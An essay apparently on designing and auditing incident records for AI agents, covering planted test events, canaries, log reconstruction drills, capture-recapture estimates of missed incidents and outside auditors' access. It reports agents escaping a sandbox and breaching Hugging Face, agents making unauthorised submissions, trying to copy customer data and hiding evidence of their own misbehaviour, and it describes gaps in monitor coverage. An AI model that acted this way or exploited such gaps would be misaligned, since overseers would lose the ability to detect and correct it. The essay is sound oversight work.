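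The case for including internal use is easier to make, because harm to people during a test is just as serious when the model isn't on sale. Developers may worry that including it would discourage them from testing dangerous behaviour. The rule could exempt misbehaviour that stays inside a test designed to provoke it, but cover anything that reaches a real outside system or gets past a control that the test wasn't meant to challenge.

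Aviation also has a useful model for independent investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, and it lets the companies and outside experts take part. Wei and Heim suggest that companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the incident. An AI equivalent should be able to choose the period it examines, which METR and Redwood couldn't do in their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. It would also need its own computing budget and staff who can read agents' logs, though many of the people with those skills work for the leading developers.

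If outsiders could more easily trace an agent's actions to its developer, for example through a run number in every message the agent sends, they would be more likely to report incidents, and developers would have more reason to report first. A run number wouldn't help with an agent that hides its origin or works through a stolen account, so investigators would still need the developer's logs to confirm who was responsible.

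The preservation duty and the safe harbour should be adopted together. A preservation duty alone makes a candid developer's legal position worse, because it guarantees that evidence of its mistakes survives. Adding a safe harbour would give the developer's explanation some protection, and the overseer could test that explanation against the preserved logs. With only a safe harbour, a company could send a polished explanation after the logs had expired, and no one could check it.

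Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while imposing sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A trial along these lines could run for two years and cover only near misses. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to report within 10 days of a flag, preserve the full record of the run, and tell anyone whose systems the agent had touched. It would lose the protection if it lied or failed to fix a known cause.

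Such a trial would be hard to evaluate with only about five frontier developers. An increase in reports could mean that companies had become more honest or that they were running more agents. The overseer should at least record how long companies take to report and how often the logs support their explanations, starting well before the trial to have a baseline.

Follow-up also needs someone with the power to enforce it. In the port example, the developer might promise to update its list of public bodies by the end of November. In December, the regulator could ask the developer to rerun the task on a dummy port website and send the result. If the agent books another inspection, the regulator has evidence that the developer broke its promise, without using the candid report. The learning body could give the same test to the other developers, whose lists may be just as outdated.

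## Checking whether the records serve their objectives

Rerunning one task on a dummy website can show whether a developer has fixed one fault. It is harder to tell whether the developer's records would reveal the next fault. The number of incidents on file doesn't help, because a log with no incidents looks the same whether the agents behaved well or the monitors failed.

Four tests give better evidence. Staff have to find an event before they can reconstruct it, and reconstruct it before they can report it accurately, so the tests follow that order. The pass marks below suit the web-browsing agent. Another developer would set its own pass marks based on the errors and delays its objectives allow.

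| Test | Objective it checks | Pass mark | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant harmless events and see whether staff find them | Detection | At most 20 of 600 missed in a quarter; a person reads each alarm within 15 minutes | Monthly batches of 200 |
| Reconstruct a past run chosen at random | Investigation | 19 of 20 runs explained within a working day | Quarterly |
| Trace reports back to raw records, and alarms forward to reports | Compliance | Every date and number has a source; at most 1 in 100 notices late or missing | Quarterly |
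| List the fields that nobody has used for a year | All | Every field has a named objective, and a use or a drill within the year | Yearly |

### Planted events

A planted event is a harmless imitation of something a monitor should catch, such as an unauthorised submission that staff stage on a dummy website. The detection objective allows 5% of events to be missed, but a limit of 10 misses among one month's 200 planted events is a poor test, because a monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would exceed it by chance in about 42% of months. A limit of 20 misses among 600 planted events over a quarter works better, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would pass nearly three times in four.

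Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the planted events and keep a sealed list of them, so that the on-call engineer doesn't know which alarms are real. The team needs the list afterwards to remove the planted events from the incident log.

The events also have to cover all the traffic, including any the monitors never receive. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If bad runs are spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that catches 95% of those it receives would catch only 71% to 89% of all bad runs. Blockchain News, a trade site, reports coverage above 99.9% for an OpenAI monitor based on GPT-5.4. The two figures may refer to different traffic, so an auditor should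 find out what each one is a percentage of.

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies' October practices also suggest *canaries*, which are decoys, such as a fake password, that staff put where no agent should be able to reach them. If an agent uses one, it has left its permitted bounds, and nobody has to judge its intentions. A canary that has never gone off may be broken, so staff should trigger each one from time to time.

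Old incidents also make good test events. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what the breach looked like when it ran the test, so a real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

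OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, so events the system never surfaces don't count against that target. If staff plant events, they know when each one happened and can measure the time from the event to the alert.

### Reconstructing, tracing and pruning

For the second test, someone picks a finished run at random and gives its number to two people who had nothing to do with it. Each has a working day to write down who started the run, what the agent was allowed to do, what it read before each important step, which actions a control blocked, and what left the company's systems. They work only from the records, because a rerun may go differently. They then compare their accounts with each other and with a record the agent couldn't write to, such as the network log. The run has to be chosen at random because staff will usually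 have tidied the records of a well-known incident.

The drill should end with the question of which other runs might have the same problem. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) includes observability among its criteria for evaluating readiness for AI incidents. It warns that an organisation that can't determine the scope of an incident may suspend far more of a system than it needs to.

Twenty drills prove little by themselves, because a team that fails one drill in ten on average would still explain at least 19 out of 20 about 39% of the time. After 80 drills in a year with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 4%. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. These exercises can show who would phone whom, but not whether the log exists.

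The third test starts from a report and traces its claims back to the logs. The entry about the shipping company's run contains three claims: the classifier timed out, the agent tried to copy customer data, and no data left. An auditor should be able to find a line of telemetry for the first claim and a tool call for the second. The third claim is the hardest to support, because a transcript that shows no transfer doesn't prove that none took place. The auditor needs the network log for all 14 minutes. If part of that log is missing, the entry should read "no transfer found".

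The auditor also takes a random sample of confirmed alarms and traces each one forward to the incident log and to any notice the company had to give, because working backwards from reports can't reveal events that were never reported.

Finally, the team should list the fields that no monitor, drill, investigation or study has used in a year. Some of these are still worth keeping. For example, the scorer's version may have gone unused because no one disputed a score, which is why a drill counts as a use. Owners should stop collecting fields that have no objective and that no drill requires, starting with those that hold personal data. The team should also list the fields that people looked for and couldn't find, such as the times of individual actions, which METR's investigators had to estimate.

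### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Staff can plant only the kinds of event they have thought of. To estimate how many real incidents everyone missed, a developer can use capture-recapture, a method from biology in which researchers tag and release some animals and then count how many in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the method and mentions that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase.

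Suppose monitors find 40 incidents in a year, people report 25, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The monitors found 10 of the 25 incidents that people reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two lists contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so about 45 remain unknown. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. The estimated total would be 83 with 12 matches and 125 with 8. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is about 60 to 140.

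The calculation assumes that the monitors are as likely to find an incident that people missed as one that people reported. This is often false, because both channels pick up the same obvious cases. Suppose there were really 300 incidents, 50 obvious and 250 subtle. Monitors find 30 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, while people report 16 and 9. Even if the channels work independently within each group, about 10 incidents will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The developer has the same three numbers as before and again estimates 100 incidents, a third of the true figure.

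The estimate can also be too high if staff don't bother to report what a monitor has already flagged, because this shrinks the overlap.

Sometimes one list contains the other. According to Blockchain News, initial tests showed that OpenAI's monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported independently, plus others. In such cases the formula always gives an estimate of no missed incidents. For example, if one list has 40 incidents and the other has 25, all of them also on the first list, the estimated total is 40 × 25 / 25 = 40. The monitor may have missed nothing, or employees may report only the cases that any monitor would catch.

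The formula also works poorly when the lists overlap too little. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) used five methods to look for patients harmed by medical care. It found 68 events, but no two methods found the same event, so the formula would divide by zero. In a hospital study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewers found adverse events in the records of 441 patients, while complaints, claims and incident reports involved 348 patients. Only 16 patients were in both groups. The formula gives an estimate of about 9,600 patients with adverse events, but this figure means little because many of the reports concerned other kinds of problems. A developer's two channels need the same definition of an incident before anyone compares their lists.

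Statisticians have ways to reduce these errors. The model in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for lists that depend on each other and for people who are not equally easy to find. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups, for example by period or region, and estimates the unrecorded incidents and deaths in each. All its reporting systems operated throughout the study, so a developer that added a monitor in June should make a separate estimate for each half of the year. It could also separate obvious incidents from subtle ones, although in the example the subtle group would probably have no matches at all. A third channel, such as people reading randomly chosen runs, would help more.

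A developer can test its estimate of how many incidents its records fail to identify by relabelling some confirmed incidents as ordinary records and checking whether the estimate accounts for them. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) relabelled a quarter, half or three-quarters of confirmed wildlife crashes as ordinary ones, then compared the estimated number of hidden crashes with the actual number. It also measured how many of the hidden crashes its model could identify individually. Passing this test would be weak evidence about the subtlest incidents, because the test uses only incidents that somebody had already found.

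Despite these problems, the method is useful for comparing channels. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, found that researchers' direct assessment of a group of patients captured 75% of cases, while the database of spontaneous reports captured only 6.1%. A developer whose channels both favour obvious incidents should treat the estimate of 100 as a probable minimum.

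### Why the count went up

Suppose the developer logs 30 incidents in the first half of the year and 90 in the second. Over the same period, agent-hours doubled from 100,000 to 200,000, and the share of planted events that the monitors found rose from 40% to 80%. Dividing each count by that share gives about 75 real incidents in the first half and 113 in the second, or 75 and 56 per 100,000 agent-hours. So the agents probably behaved better in the second half, although the number of logged incidents tripled.

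This correction works only if the planted events are about as hard to find as real ones. Staff can also apply the new monitor to stored runs from the first half of the year. If it finds many incidents that the old monitor missed, better detection explains part of the rise. They can test the old and new models on the same tasks, with the same environment and scorer. If the new model fails more often, its behaviour has probably got worse, at least on those tasks. Someone should also check whether the counting rule changed, for example because staff started logging each repeated submission separately.

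Hospitals have seen error counts rise because detection improved. In *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department*, nurses filled in a special form for a month and reported 288 errors, or 1.2% of the doses given, far more than the hospital's usual reporting system detected.

Measured rates also vary between studies, from 0.006 to 13.3 per 100 patients across the 32 studies that *Incidence, causes, and consequences of preventable adverse drug reactions occurring in inpatients* compares. Studies that relied on voluntary or prompted reporting found significantly lower rates than those that used other methods. Some of the spread comes from differences in definition, since the study with the highest rate included events that had caused no harm.

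### When a low count becomes the goal

Suppose the head of safety earns a bonus if the log shows fewer than 10 incidents a quarter. Staff can meet the target without any change in the agents' behavior by raising the alarm threshold, merging separate incidents into one, or classing borderline incidents as near misses. They may not do this deliberately. A reviewer who knows that the log already holds nine incidents has a reason to see the next flag as a false alarm.

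Hospital studies suggest how far such a target could distort a count. In the comparison of patient records with reports, healthcare professionals had reported only 2% of the adverse events that reviewers found. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* describes significant under-reporting even where hospitals encourage staff to report, and detection rates up to eight times higher with direct surveillance or computerised methods. It adds that voluntary reports tend to miss the more serious events. A hospital that wanted a low count could get one by giving up record reviews and relying on staff reports. These studies did not measure the effect of a target, but where staff already leave out most events, rewarding low counts is likely to make under-reporting worse.

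Companies have a similar temptation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Other developers may conclude that having a long list of incidents is dangerous. Such totals also depend on who is counting. The security executive who wrote in TechRadar found roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, but put the real number for all four at over 80.

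Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports. A developer that rewarded staff for high counts in this way would probably get many trivial reports. It would do better to reward staff for the share of planted events they find and the share of promised fixes that pass a retest, because withholding reports improves neither share.

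### Who checks, and what they can open

Internal auditors can run the four tests most often. They can open customers' logs under the company's existing privacy rules, but they work for the executives whose records they check. The October practices therefore recommend that independent outside auditors assess monitoring and incident detection. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months and can investigate a question across systems.

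Outsiders' access to records varies a lot, and some reviews depend heavily on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With such documents, a reviewer can check an argument but not whether the raw logs support it.

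Four other arrangements from 2026 gave outsiders more access. METR published the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the second arrangement, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the third. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms of the fourth, which involves Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

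| Arrangement | Access to records | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood: Hugging Face breach | Copies of the message board and transcripts, with more data on request | No direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could say whether anything important was missing |
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Accompanied on site, on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary only; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
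| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic; METR can publicly question redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Monitoring systems, flagged behaviours, intervention records and relevant training data | Selected models and data | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

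The most important term of an auditor's access to records is who chooses the sample. If the company selects the logs, the auditor can't run a random reconstruction drill, however many logs arrive. The blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. He seems right on this point, since OpenAI provides access according to "what each evaluation needs" and someone has to decide what that is.

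Customer data is another gap. METR can't access it at Anthropic, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. Outsiders therefore have little chance under these arrangements to check whether developers notice harm in customers' runs. An auditor could check some of this by opening dummy customer accounts and planting events in them, without exposing anyone's conversations.

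Publication terms affect what a reader can conclude when an evaluator publishes nothing. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. If one of them doesn't publish, it may have found nothing, or Anthropic may have refused approval. Apollo can use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, but Apollo is allowed to disclose a refusal to attest. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so a contract for such work should include a retest.

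The companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes discussions about barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to notice that two labs' logs have the same gap.

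### When to rewrite an objective

Each objective has a review date, but some events, such as a new capability, should bring the review forward. If the web-browsing agent gains the ability to make payments, the developer needs to define an unauthorised payment before the release. Other capabilities threaten the log itself, and an objective that relies on the agent's transcript alone then needs a second source. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat their observability tools as security-critical infrastructure. National Law Review reports that the agencies want operators to treat any model output that a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor.

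New laws and guidance can also make an objective out of date. For example, to meet New York's 72-hour deadline from January 2027, developers need to record when someone determined that an incident had occurred, and that person's name. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its guidance on log management, and that the update could cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence.

When an outsider finds an incident first, as happened several times in 2026, staff should look for it in their own records. If it is there, they need to change who reads the records or how soon. Otherwise, they need to record different fields or keep the records longer.

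An alarm that nobody acted on requires a different change. After the 27 June alert that Axios reported, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. More fields in the record would probably not have changed that decision. The objective needed a clearer rule for stopping a test and someone with the authority to apply it. A developer could require a revision within 30 days whenever an alarm that staff dismissed turns out to have been correct.

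OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run and every use of its models that involved tools. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent. After a change of that size, the developer should run the four tests again, starting with planted events of the kind that staff missed.
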